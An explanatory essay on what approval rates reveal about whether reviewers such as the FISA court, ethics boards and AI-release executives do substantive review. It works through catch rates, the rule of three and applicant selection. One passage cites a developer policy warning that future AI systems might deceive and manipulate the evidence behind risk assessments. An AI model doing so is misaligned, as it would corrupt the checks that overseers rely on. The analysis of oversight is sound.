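# What approval rates show about whether human sign-off is substantive

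## Why approval rates are used to judge reviewers

Many proposals need sign-off from a named person or body before they can go ahead. Judges sign warrants, ethics committees approve medical studies, and executives at AI companies approve the release of new models. Outsiders can seldom watch these reviewers at work, so they often judge them by their approval rate, the share of submissions they approve. When the rate is close to 100 percent, critics tend to call the reviewer a rubber stamp, meaning someone who approves whatever is submitted.

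The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court), which rules in secret on government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists. Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies sent the court about 33,900 requests, and its judges denied eleven. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, calculates an approval rate of 99.97 percent and collects reactions to it. The law professor Laura Donohue told a Senate committee that such a remarkable success rate raised a serious question about whether the court was doing its intended job. Theodore Ruger had already written in 2007 that the government did better there than in any other American court. After Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency in June 2013, President Obama assured the public that judges oversaw the surveillance programs.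 An article from the following days, *FISA Court Has Rejected .03 Percent Of All Government Surveillance Requests* (2013), cited the eleven denials and immediately questioned how much oversight the judges provided.

Judges who have served on the FISA court reject the label "rubber stamp". Braun (2013), in *Former judge denies being NSA 'rubber stamp'*, reported that James Robertson, a former member of the court, told a federal oversight board in July 2013 that its judges had been scrupulous and had repeatedly sent back flawed warrants. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reported that James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, also denied the charge at a privacy conference in March 2026, recalling that it was the big criticism when he joined the court. By their own counts, the judges require changes to between a fifth and a quarter of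 applications. Clarke thinks the approval rate is a poor guide because agencies have little reason to submit requests that they expect to lose.

Lin (2015) observes in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* that both sides of the dispute over the court argue from the same figures. In 2013 the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance; the court denied none and modified 34. Critics take figures like these as proof that the judges sign anything, while people with first-hand experience of the process take them as proof that the government prepares its applications with great care. Lin suspected that neither explanation was entirely true. Both sides accept the record of what the judges did, so their dispute is over what the judges would have done with worse applications.

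### Three settings for the same question

Congress set up the FISA court in 1978. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven federal district judges for terms of up to seven years, and one of them is on duty in Washington each week. Its proceedings are *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears only from the applicant, the executive branch. Reggie Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, described the routine in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court attorney checks the proposal against the statute, often telephones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis that identifies any weaknesses. The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government usually files its final application only after receiving that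 view.

Institutional review boards, or IRBs, do a similar job for science. These committees must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Their members read the study plan and consent forms and ask whether the risks to participants are reasonable given what the study might achieve, and whether people will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can approve the study, refuse it, or require changes first.

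Deployment sign-off is an AI developer's internal decision that a model may be released or put to use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

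People who approve releases at AI developers rely on test evidence, much of which AI systems now produce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the safety report that accompanied their release in September. Its investigation of misaligned behavior generated tens of thousands of test transcripts. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and AI models did much of the reviewing. Anthropic also gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the report's section on misaligned behavior and access to internal staff discussions, and asked whether the draft was a fair summary. The model judged it accurate, with some reservations about what it left out, and Anthropic published that assessment. Anyone who approves a release on this basis relies on tests that no person has read in full.

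Anthropic expects reliance on AI systems to grow. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a stage at which AI systems can automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams. By then, these systems might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and they might also be good at deception. Anthropic recommends that developers at that stage work to very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

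### What makes a sign-off substantive

A proposal is unfit if it fails the standard the reviewer has to apply. A sign-off is substantive if the reviewer would have stopped an unfit version of the proposal or insisted on changes that fixed the fault. If the reviewer would have approved the unfit version anyway, the sign-off added nothing, even if the actual proposal was sound.

Boasberg said that judges on the FISA court ask how an agency knows that the target, and not the target's wife, will use a particular computer. Suppose two judges would each sign an application that answers this well, but only one of them would send it back if the answer were missing. Both would issue the same order on the complete application, so nobody reading the order could tell which judge would have rejected the application without the answer.

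The test also needs to specify *how* the imagined proposal is unfit. A reviewer might notice every missing document but never notice a false statement in a complete file. Calling a review process substantive therefore makes little sense without naming the faults it would catch. Most real reviewers probably pass the test for some faults and fail it for others.

People often confuse this question with how strict the reviewer is. James Carr, another former FISA judge, defended the court by saying that the government gets its way so often because the law sets a low standard of probable cause, not because the judges are spineless. Clarke doubts this explanation, since courts that apply more demanding standards approve about as often. But Carr's distinction is sound whether or not it explains the approval rates. A judge can apply a low standard faithfully and stop every application that falls below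 it. Anyone who thinks the standard is too low has a complaint with Congress, which wrote it, not with the judge. And a reviewer who had a very demanding standard but chose the refusals at random would look strict and still fail the test completely.

How long a review takes is no better a measure than the approval rate. Most FISA applications run on a seven-day cycle because proposals are due a week ahead under the court's rules, so an application that takes a judge ten minutes and one that takes a whole day can both spend a week at the court. Reading time is more informative than waiting time, and Walton mentioned that judges spend longer than usual on requests to collect telephone records in bulk. But reading time doesn't show how good the review was, since an experienced reader may immediately spot a fatal gap that a tired one would miss after an hour.

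Independence is harder to separate from substance, because it plausibly makes substantive review more likely. Robertson kept the two separate. In the same testimony in which he denied that the judges were rubber stamps, he said that a judge needs to hear both sides and that the process needed an adversary. On his account, the judges were really reviewing, but they heard only one side. Steven Bradbury, a former Justice Department lawyer, replied that any adversary would have to be a government officer because the material was secret. Royce Lamberth, who headed the court from 1995 to 2002, called the rubber-stamp perception wrong in the Associated Press' *Federal judge*, but he pointed instead to his own reputation for taking on the government. That is a good reason to think he was willing to refuse, but it doesn't show that a judge with only the government's papers would have known when to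 refuse.

The same goes for AI developers. Executives who approve their own company's model have an interest in releasing it, so it's reasonable to worry that they would approve an unfit one. But that worry is a reason to look for evidence about what they would do. An outside reviewer with poor access to the test results might catch fewer problems than the executives would.

### The basic measures

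The table below defines a few more terms needed to measure any of this. The first four examples use an imaginary committee that receives 200 proposals in a year, and the last two come from the FISA procedure that Walton described.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of submitted proposals that are unfit | 20 of the 200 proposals fail the committee's standard: 10 percent |
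| Catch rate | The share of unfit proposals that the reviewer stops | The committee stops 15 of those 20: 75 percent |
| False rejection rate | The share of fit proposals that the reviewer stops | The committee also stops 9 of the 180 sound proposals: 5 percent |
| First-pass approval rate | The share of proposals that the reviewer approves in the form in which they first arrived | The committee passes 120 of the 200 untouched: 60 percent |
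| Material change | A change that results from the review and alters what the proposal permits, its safeguards or the evidence for it, and not merely its wording | A judge authorizes surveillance for a shorter period than the government requested |
| Withdrawal | The author takes a proposal back before a formal decision, often after a hint that it would fail | The government drops an application on learning that the judge does not intend to approve it |

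The catch rate expresses the counterfactual test as a number. If a reviewer sends back an unfit proposal and approves it only after a material change fixes the fault, the reviewer has stopped the unfit version, and that should count as a catch. The official tally may record the same case as an approval.

Anyone with access to the files could calculate the first-pass approval rate and count the withdrawals. Calculating the base rate, the catch rate or the false rejection rate also requires establishing which proposals were unfit, and the reviewer's own verdicts can't settle that without assuming the reviewer was right. Material changes are harder to count than withdrawals but easier to establish than these three rates. Walton conceded that it can be a judgment call whether a modification is substantial and whether the court alone caused it.

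The approval rate depends on what counts as a submission and what counts as an approval. Suppose an agency shows a reviewer ten drafts, withdraws two after a discouraging phone call, and files the other eight, all of which the reviewer approves. The approval rate is 100 percent of the filed proposals but 80 percent of the drafts. If the reviewer also demanded material changes to three of the eight, the first-pass approval rate is 50 percent of the drafts. Lin made a similar comparison for the FISA court, writing that critics could still call it a rubber stamp if it approved 76 percent of applications without change, but that 76 percent is a long way from 99 percent.

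### Why the approval rate gets used anyway

With all these measures to choose from, people still reach for the approval rate, and they have some decent reasons.

Approval rates are easy to calculate. For years the Attorney General sent Congress annual figures on FISA applications, and a 2015 law requires the courts' own administrators to publish how many the court granted, modified or denied. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports those counts in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists the numbers by year. Anyone can work out an approval rate from these figures, whereas working out a catch rate would take a security clearance and knowledge of surveillance law.

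Approval rates are also often the only information available. Common Dreams (2013) reported that the court had approved all 1,856 applications for surveillance and searches in 2012, and that the public learned nothing about its decisions beyond such numbers. Boasberg said that the court has since published more of its opinions, but that in an ordinary approval the judge reads the material and signs without writing an opinion. Lin similarly noted that insiders know how the process works but probably can't talk about it.

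The approval rate also lets people compare reviewers, which may be its strongest attraction, and it appeals to the FISA court's defenders as much as to its critics. In *The Data on FISA Warrants*, Brenner (2013), a former head of US counterintelligence, called the 99 percent figure misleading and then used the same kind of figure to defend the court. From 2008 to 2012, courts refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps, an approval rate of 99.96 percent, which made the FISA court look strict by comparison. Walton had made the same comparison in a footnote.

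But neither of them gave the FISA court's rate for those five years, and using its 33-year record instead reverses the order. The wiretap courts refused about 0.037 percent of applications and the FISA court about 0.032 percent, so the FISA court was very slightly more lenient. The comparison is based on only sixteen refusals in total, and it gives a routine renewal the same weight as a request to use a new surveillance technique.

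Brenner named two numbers that would make a better comparison: how many ordinary warrant applications courts modify before granting, and how many they deny.

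## What can be calculated from an approval rate alone

Either of those numbers would give another approval rate to compare with the FISA court's. Arithmetic is enough to work out how much any such rate can establish.

### One equation, three unknowns

A reviewer can stop a proposal rightly or wrongly. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. A share *b* of all proposals is unfit, and the reviewer stops a share *s* of those, so correct stops make up *b* × *s* of the total. The other proposals, a share 1 − *b*, are fit, and the reviewer stops a share *f* of those by mistake. Adding the two gives the rejection rate, *R*:

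*R* = *b*·*s* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

The approval rate is 1 − *R*. For the imaginary committee described earlier, *R* is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.12, so the committee stops 24 of its 200 proposals and approves 88 percent. Although *b*, *s* and *f* determine the approval rate, they can't be calculated from it, because infinitely many combinations of the three give an *R* of 0.12.

Epidemiologists have faced this problem for decades. When they survey a population with an imperfect test, *b* is the share of people who have the disease, *s* is the share of sick people who test positive, and *f* is the share of healthy people who test positive. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three unknowns but the survey supplies only the share of positive results. They add that the mathematics is the same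 whether a researcher wants to know how common the disease is or how good the test is. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, apply the word "test" to any means of classifying individuals, which would seem to include a judge who sorts applications into fit and unfit.

The same equation appears in recent research on AI models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) begins with the extreme case of a grader that marks every answer correct, and so gives a score of 100 percent however many answers are wrong. This grader is a pure rubber stamp, with *s* and *f* both zero, and its approval rate carries no information about the proposals. But a perfect grader would also give a score of 100 percent if every answer were right.

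### The FISA figures

Eleven denials in 33,900 requests is a rejection rate of about 0.032 percent. For simplicity, suppose the court never denied a request that deserved approval, so *f* = 0 and the equation becomes *R* = *b*·*s*. A "stop" here means a formal denial, because that is what the official tally counted. A request that the government repaired before filing its final version counts as fit.

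Each row of this table produces exactly the record that the court has.

| Share of requests that were unfit | Unfit requests | Catch rate | Unfit requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032% | 11 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.035% | 12 | about 90% | 1 |
| 0.065% | 22 | 50% | 11 |
| 1% | 339 | about 3% | 328 |
| 10% | 3,390 | about 0.3% | 3,379 |

In the second row, the court is excellent, having approved only one bad request in 33 years. In the fourth, it is close to useless, and hundreds of people came under surveillance on applications the court should have rejected under the law. The approval rate fits both rows equally well, so which one someone finds more plausible depends on what they already believed about the agencies.

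Without the assumption that *f* = 0, the approval rate shows even less. The court might have caught no unsound requests and denied eleven sound ones by mistake. Nobody seems to believe this, but the approval rate doesn't rule it out.

The court denied only eleven requests of any kind, so it can't have denied many sound ones. It also can't have received many unfit final applications and formally denied most of them. The approval rate is therefore quite informative for an agency worried about an obstructive court, but it doesn't show how many unfit requests the court approved, which is the public's worry.

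### Twenty approvals in a row

Unlike the FISA court, which has a long record, an AI developer makes few deployment decisions. Anthropic (2026) listed 14 models on its Transparency Hub with release dates from the start of the year to early October. Two pairs each share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so there are 12 separate models. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, went only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Whether that counts as an approval or a refusal depends on whether the decision-makers were considering a proposal for limited or general release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page presents a similar ambiguity on a larger scale, since its recent entries mix new models with updates to existing ones, and a count of decisions could include or exclude the updates.

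Suppose a developer's leadership has considered 20 releases and approved all 20. The observed rejection rate is zero, but the true rate, meaning the rate at which these people would reject similar proposals in the long run, could be higher. If it were 5 percent, the chance of 20 straight approvals would be 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, so such a run would be unremarkable. If it were 14 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent, and at any higher rejection rate it would be smaller still. Because 5 percent is the conventional cutoff, statisticians call 14 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the true rejection rate.

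For *n* approvals, the bound is the value of *R* that solves (1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05. A shortcut called the rule of three puts it at roughly 3/*n*. This works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *R*) is close to −*R* when *R* is small, so *n* × *R* is close to 3. For 20 approvals, the shortcut gives 15 percent, while the exact bound is 14 percent. If leadership had approved all 12 separate models on Anthropic's list, the exact bound would be 22 percent. The FISA court denied none of the 1,588 electronic surveillance requests of 2013, which gives a bound of about 0.2 percent.

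In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, who were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no serious accidents. They credited it to the statistician Hanley, who asked in a 1983 paper whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. None of the published series they examined included a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% of operations for the largest series to 12% for the smallest.

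Applying the rule to reviewers takes some care because it assumes that decisions are independent and all carry the same chance of rejection. Deployment decisions probably violate this, because the same few executives judge successive versions of similar models, so 20 such decisions may provide less information than 20 independent ones. Using the upper bound is also cautious for a surgeon planning for risk, but an outsider who treats 14 percent as the rate at which executives reject models is being generous, since nobody has seen them reject one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the event instead.

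And the bound applies only to *R*. After 20 approvals the catch rate could still be anything from zero to 100 percent.

### Comparing two explanations

Another way to weigh a run of approvals is to compare how probable it would be under each of two explanations. The ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the run should multiply someone's odds between the two explanations.

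A reviewer who rejects 5 percent of submissions will approve 20 in a row 36 percent of the time, while one who never rejects anything is certain to. A run of 20 approvals is therefore about 2.8 times as likely to come from the reviewer who never rejects. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now put the probability that the reviewer never rejects at about 74 percent. That shift is modest, and someone who began at 20 percent would still think it more likely than not that the reviewer sometimes rejects.

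After 100 straight approvals, the likelihood ratio is about 169 to 1 in favor of a reviewer who approves everything over one who rejects one submission in twenty. Someone who started at even odds would now be more than 99 percent confident that the reviewer approves everything, and hardly anyone could still believe that the reviewer rejects one in twenty.

A 5 percent rejection rate depends on the applicants as well as the reviewer, so the ratio of 169 to 1 doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is a rubber stamp. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of unfit submissions and never rejects a fit one will reject 5 percent only if about one submission in eighteen is unfit. If only one in a thousand is unfit, the same reviewer will reject 0.09 percent and will approve 100 in a row 91 percent of the time. A rubber stamp would always approve all 100, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and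 100 approvals barely distinguish the two. Reaching 169 to 1 here would take roughly 5,700 consecutive approvals, and the result would still depend on the guess that one submission in a thousand is unfit.

A long unbroken run of approvals can refute the claim that a reviewer often rejects proposals. It is evidence of whether the reviewer would reject an unfit proposal only to the extent that the run included unfit proposals.

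### Why a lower approval rate proves little either

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how careful reviewers are, though those who refuse more often tend to look better. Clarke collected approval rates from other *ex parte* proceedings, some of them well below 99 percent. The US Patent and Trademark Office had granted 92 percent of 12,874 requests to reexamine a patent since 1981, and Connecticut courts granted 90 percent of requests for domestic abuse restraining orders between 2009 and 2013. The patent office's refusal rate was therefore about 250 times the FISA court's.

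Rejections can be random. If a reviewer stops fit and unfit proposals equally often, then *s* = *f*, and *R* equals *s* regardless of the base rate. An office that rejected 8 percent of its files at random would report the same 92 percent approval rate as one that read every page and rejected 8 percent.

Rejections can also be mistaken, and when unfit proposals are rare, most rejections may be. Lewis and Torgerson describe an example from a British cattle farm, where they estimate that just under 1 percent of the herd had tuberculosis. The follow-up blood test detects 91 percent of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5 percent of healthy ones. An animal that tests positive has only a 20 percent chance of being infected, because healthy animals far outnumber infected ones. A review board with the same error rates and the same share of unfit proposals would reject about 4 percent of submissions,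 and four out of five of those would be sound.

In principle, every rejection could be an error. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalyzed an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, that had found 50 positive results. If the test's false positive rate was high enough, all 50 could have been false positives, with nobody in the county infected. The virus was known to be spreading, so people could rule that out by common sense. An outsider looking at a secret court or a company's leadership has less background knowledge with which to rule out that every rejection was an error.

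Finally, people can stage rejections. An applicant who wants the reviewer to look strict can submit a few proposals that nobody means to carry out, or the reviewer can refuse something minor on the understanding that it will be resubmitted the next week. This takes little effort. If the agencies had added about 1,770 hopeless requests to their 33,900, or about 54 a year, and the FISA court had denied them all, its approval rate would have been 95 percent without any change in how it treated real requests. An AI developer with 20 approvals could bring its rate down to 95 percent by submitting one sham proposal for rejection.

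A sham submission can raise the rejection rate even if the reviewer doesn't know it is a sham. An honest reviewer may refuse it because its faults are glaring. That refusal is genuine, and it is some evidence that the reviewer stops glaring faults, but it gives little reason to expect the reviewer to stop subtle ones. A target for the rejection rate would therefore be a poor way to make review stricter, because everyone involved could meet it without catching anything that matters.

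### What would break the tie

The equation becomes solvable when information about *b* or *s* arrives from somewhere other than the reviewer's own verdicts. (Strictly, *f* must be known too, but for a reviewer who rejects almost nothing it has to be tiny.)

It is quicker to measure the catch rate directly, by giving the reviewer proposals with known faults, such as planted errors, and counting how many the reviewer stops. The base rate among ordinary proposals then doesn't matter, and a small sample is much less of a problem. If a reviewer catches 20 unfit proposals out of 20, the rule of three, applied in reverse, puts the catch rate above about 86 percent at the same level of confidence, whereas 20 ordinary approvals establish nothing about it. The result applies only to faults like the ones in the test. Lewis and Torgerson stress the corresponding point in medicine, that a test's accuracy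 can change from one population to another.

An independent estimate of the base rate would also be enough to calculate the catch rate, which is *R*/*b* when *f* = 0. The estimate could come from knowledge of how applicants choose what to submit, or from an audit. If auditors with a reliable standard drew 300 of the FISA court's approved applications at random and found three that were unfit, that would suggest about 339 unfit applications among all the approvals. Adding the eleven denials would bring the total to about 350, for a catch rate of 11 out of 350, or 3 percent.

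An audit that finds no unfit applications is harder to use. If a sample of 300 approved applications contains none, the rule of three still allows an unfit rate of up to 1 percent, so the court's catch rate could still be as low as 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the court caught at least half of the unfit requests, the auditors would have to read more than 7,000 approved files and find none unfit. Where unfit proposals are very rare, auditing approvals can expose a bad reviewer quickly, but it takes a very large sample to vindicate a good one.

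Once both error rates are known, the equation can also be turned round to estimate how many unfit proposals arrive:

*b* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Habibzadeh and colleagues apply this to a survey in Andorra, where 9.7 percent of 70,389 people tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. The corrected figure is 10.5 percent, with a margin from 8.2 to 12.9. Had they ignored the uncertainty about the test's accuracy, the margin would have been 10.3 to 10.8. The margin is wider because the test was checked on only 96 people, and surveying more people could not remove the extra width. Similarly, thousands of routine decisions can't make up for testing a reviewer on too few cases.

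The correction is also fragile. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) repeats a warning from epidemiology against applying it indiscriminately, because its variance grows with the inverse square of the gap between *s* and *f*, so halving the gap quadruples it. For a reviewer with a very high approval rate, small errors in *f* are enough to make its result useless. If a trial put the FISA court's false rejection rate at 0.1 percent, which is very low by most standards, the formula would return a negative number of unfit requests. Lewis and Torgerson note that an impossible result like this means the assumed error rates are wrong for the population in question.

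Reviewers' error rates can be estimated even when nobody knows which proposals are unfit. Lewis and Torgerson describe Hui and Walter's method of doing this by combining several imperfect tests. If three reviewers judge the same proposals separately, their verdicts can fall into eight patterns, such as two approvals and a refusal by the third. The total number of proposals is fixed, so the patterns give seven independent counts. There are also seven unknowns, the base rate and two error rates for each reviewer, and the equations can be solved.

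The method assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Lewis and Torgerson consider this assumption hard to defend even for medical tests, unless the tests rely on different biology. Reviewers who work from the same file are unlikely to make independent errors. If an applicant has left something out, all three will probably miss it, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that the application was sound.

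## How applicants choose what to submit

Applicants decide what to submit, so the base rate of unfit proposals can depend on the reviewer. The calculations so far have treated it as fixed. Anyone who expects a reviewer to catch an unfit proposal has a reason to repair it or drop it first, so a good reviewer may see very few unfit proposals. Clarke therefore argues that the FISA court's approval rate is no evidence against the court, because the requests that reach its judges aren't a random sample of the cases in which an agency would like a warrant, and agencies adjust their requests to what the judges will accept.

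### Why losing requests rarely arrive

Clarke argues that an agency usually won't apply if it expects to lose. A request takes up the time of lawyers and intelligence staff, and the Justice Department has complained that the work diverts scarce experts. Losing also embarrasses lawyers who appear repeatedly before the same few judges.

An agency can avoid submitting requests that would be denied only if it can predict the ruling. After 33,900 requests, the executive branch's lawyers should have a good idea of how the court will treat the next one. When they are unsure, they usually learn the judge's preliminary view before the final filing and can then improve or abandon the request.

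Clarke thinks this preview is especially important in bringing the approval rate so close to 100 percent. Without it, a good request might have an 80 percent chance of approval, a very good one 90 percent and an excellent one 99 percent. The government would presumably file many of the good ones and lose some of them. With the preview, the government either finds out how to make a good request excellent or learns that the request will fail.

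Clarke gives no formula, but a simple one shows how much depends on the preview. Suppose an approval is worth *B* to the applicant, preparing the request costs *C*, and a rejection costs a further *L* in lost credibility. If the chance of approval is *p*, filing is worthwhile when *p*·*B* − (1 − *p*)·*L* is greater than *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose an applicant gains 100 from an approval, loses 5 by preparing the request, and loses nothing more if it is rejected. The applicant should then file any request with a better than 5 percent chance of approval. If the applicant also loses 400 from a rejection, the threshold rises to 81 percent. For the threshold to reach 99 percent, the loss from a rejection would have to be 9,400, or 94 times the gain from an approval, which is hard to believe for a routine surveillance request. So caution alone probably can't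 explain an approval rate of 99.97 percent, unless nearly all the government's requests were almost certain to be approved to begin with. The preview can explain it, because the government no longer has to guess whether a request will be approved.

The law professor Geoffrey Stone had made a simpler version of the argument in July 2013, in HuffPost's *Reflections on the FISA Court*. He argued that government lawyers would be very careful not to file weak submissions because they need the judges to trust them. He also had little doubt that, without the court, the National Security Agency and the FBI would authorize many kinds of investigations that fall short of its standards. If he is right, much of the court's effect is to deter weak requests, which a count of denials doesn't measure.

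### Why one-sided review does not produce an even split

Clarke borrowed the idea of selection from research on lawsuits. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the disputes that go to trial are not representative of all disputes. They predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of their trials whatever the legal standard. Clarke predicts a success rate near 100 percent in one-sided proceedings, because the applicant has nobody to settle with.

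Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the original model. Each dispute falls on a line according to how far the defendant's behavior departed from what the law requires. The plaintiff wins if the dispute lies past a fixed point, the legal standard. Neither side knows the exact position, so each estimates it with some random error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance exceeds the defendant's by more than the money they would jointly save by settling, divided by the amount at stake. If $100,000 is at stake and settling would save the two sides $20,000 between them, the plaintiff's estimate must be more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

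Gaps that large arise mainly in close cases. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they will put the plaintiff's chances at 50 percent and 16 percent, and they go to trial because of the 34-point gap. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the chances become 2.2 percent and 0.1 percent, a gap of about 2 points, so they settle. Close cases therefore go to trial more often, and they are about as likely to fall on one side of the standard as the other. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent as the two sides' estimates become more accurate, provided both have the same amount at stake.

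An agency applying *ex parte* has no opposing party to settle with, and it gets nothing if it doesn't file. So it will file the clear winners that would have settled in a lawsuit, and drop only the requests it expects to lose. Suppose that of 100 possible cases, 40 are sure to succeed, 40 are sure to fail and 20 could go either way. In ordinary litigation, only the 20 uncertain cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win about ten. The agency might file the 40 sure winners and the 20 uncertain requests, and win 50 out of 60, or 83 percent. If the judge tells it beforehand which ten of the uncertain requests will succeed, it files 50 and wins them all.

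The evidence on selection in real litigation is mixed. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts judged whether patients in medical malpractice claims had suffered from a medical error. Only 10 percent of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one, so the parties were settling the stronger claims. But a study of New York cases found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

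Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's view that one can infer nothing about the legal standard from win rates. Priest and Klein thought that 99 percent of American cases settled, but the true figure is closer to two-thirds. Selection is therefore only partial, and differences in win rates between judges, or over time, can still be informative. This is a good reason not to extend Clarke's argument to the claim that approval rates are never informative. This objection probably applies less to the FISA court, where the preview makes selection much more complete than in ordinary litigation.

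### Other courts that hear only one side

Clarke checked the prediction against other *ex parte* proceedings. State and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and courts approved 99.93 percent of them. Delayed-notice warrants let investigators search a place and inform the owner later. In the year to September 2008, courts granted 760 of 763 applications for these warrants and 527 of 528 requests to extend the delay.

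These figures are good evidence against Ruger's remark that the government's success at the FISA court is unparalleled, but they don't show that the courts are equally strict. Other courts refused wiretaps about twice as often as the FISA court refused requests, and delayed-notice warrants about twelve times as often, though the second comparison rests on three refusals.

Clarke uses these figures to question Judge Carr's explanation that the legal standard is low. To get a wiretap, an agency must show probable cause that someone has committed or will commit a crime. For a delayed-notice warrant, it must also show that the delay is necessary, yet courts approve nearly all requests for both. Clarke makes the same argument against people who attribute the court's approval rate to its many Republican appointees, since the judges who approve wiretaps are politically much more mixed. The Federation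 of American Scientists similarly dismissed the claim that Chief Justice Roberts's appointments had reshaped the court in the government's favor, because the court's approval rate was close to 100 percent both before and after them.

But if Clarke's model is right, the last of these arguments fails. Agencies facing more deferential judges would send them bolder requests, and the judges would approve the same share as before. The model therefore predicts a steady approval rate whether or not the new judges were more deferential. Similarly, the comparison with wiretaps suggests that neither a low standard nor political sympathy is needed to explain the FISA court's approval rate, but it can't show that the judges weren't too lenient.

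### A lax reviewer gets the same record

Critics of the FISA court objected to more than its approval rate. In her testimony to the Senate, Donohue (2013) pointed to orders for business records, which few people had examined. The court granted all 751 applications for them between 2005 and 2012, and a single order could cover millions of records on millions of people. No lawyer argued the other side. Techdirt's *How Three Decades Of Conservative Chief Justices Turned The FISA Court Into A Rubber Stamp* (2013) quoted Ruger, who accepted that the court's changes to applications suggested the judges were taking a real look. He thought it was more important whether the court was a balanced check on the government, and that the changes didn't show whether it was.

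Clarke's argument doesn't settle it either, because applicants also learn what a lax reviewer will approve. If 50 of the 100 possible requests meet the legal standard, a court that applies the standard correctly and makes its views known in advance will receive those 50 and approve them all. A lax court that would accept 80, including 30 unfit ones, will receive those 80 and approve them all. A rubber-stamp court will receive and approve all 100. All three courts have an approval rate of 100 percent, but the base rate of unfit requests is zero at the first, 37.5 percent at the lax court and 50 percent at the rubber-stamp court.

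The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records shows how a repeat applicant learns what a court will accept. The FISA court first approved the program in May 2006 and renewed it 34 times over the next seven years. Most of the records concerned Americans whom nobody was investigating. Donohue, who considers the program illegal, quotes a 2009 order in which Judge Walton wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough to deny the application. The court had approved the program anyway because the government swore that it was vital and agreed to restrictions on using the data. After a few renewals, the government had good reason to expect another approval, and Clarke's model would predict that the court would approve every application from then on.

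Clarke accepts as credible the objection that the courts in the comparison may be rubber stamps too. If they are, he replies, the dispute is really about *ex parte* proceedings in general, not the failings of one court. He also mentions a difference that weakens the comparison. Prosecutors usually introduce wiretap evidence at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. Agencies therefore have a reason to avoid unfit wiretap requests even if the judge who first sees them would sign anything. That reason is mostly absent for FISA surveillance, so two courts may have the same approval rate for different reasons.

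### When submitting is cheap

The selection argument depends on conditions that don't hold everywhere. If preparing a proposal takes almost no effort or money and a rejection does no harm, the threshold in the formula falls towards zero, and applicants should submit anything with the slightest chance of approval. If a reviewer still approves 99 percent of proposals under those conditions, applicants' selectiveness can't easily explain the high rate.

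Applicants also differ in how burdensome they find submitting. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, Eisenberg and Farber model the decision to sue as depending on the plaintiff's own costs, which they assume vary more among individuals than among corporations. Someone who finds suing easy, or even enjoys it, will bring weaker claims.

Selection is also weaker when applicants can't predict the ruling. Many people who ask a Connecticut court for a domestic abuse restraining order are presumably asking for the first time, without a government lawyer's long experience of the court. That may be part of why the approval rate there is 90 percent and not 99.9 percent. Even an experienced applicant will struggle to predict the ruling on a new kind of question, such as whether to release the first model with some dangerous ability. A long run of approvals on such questions would be harder to attribute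 to applicants' good judgment about what to submit.

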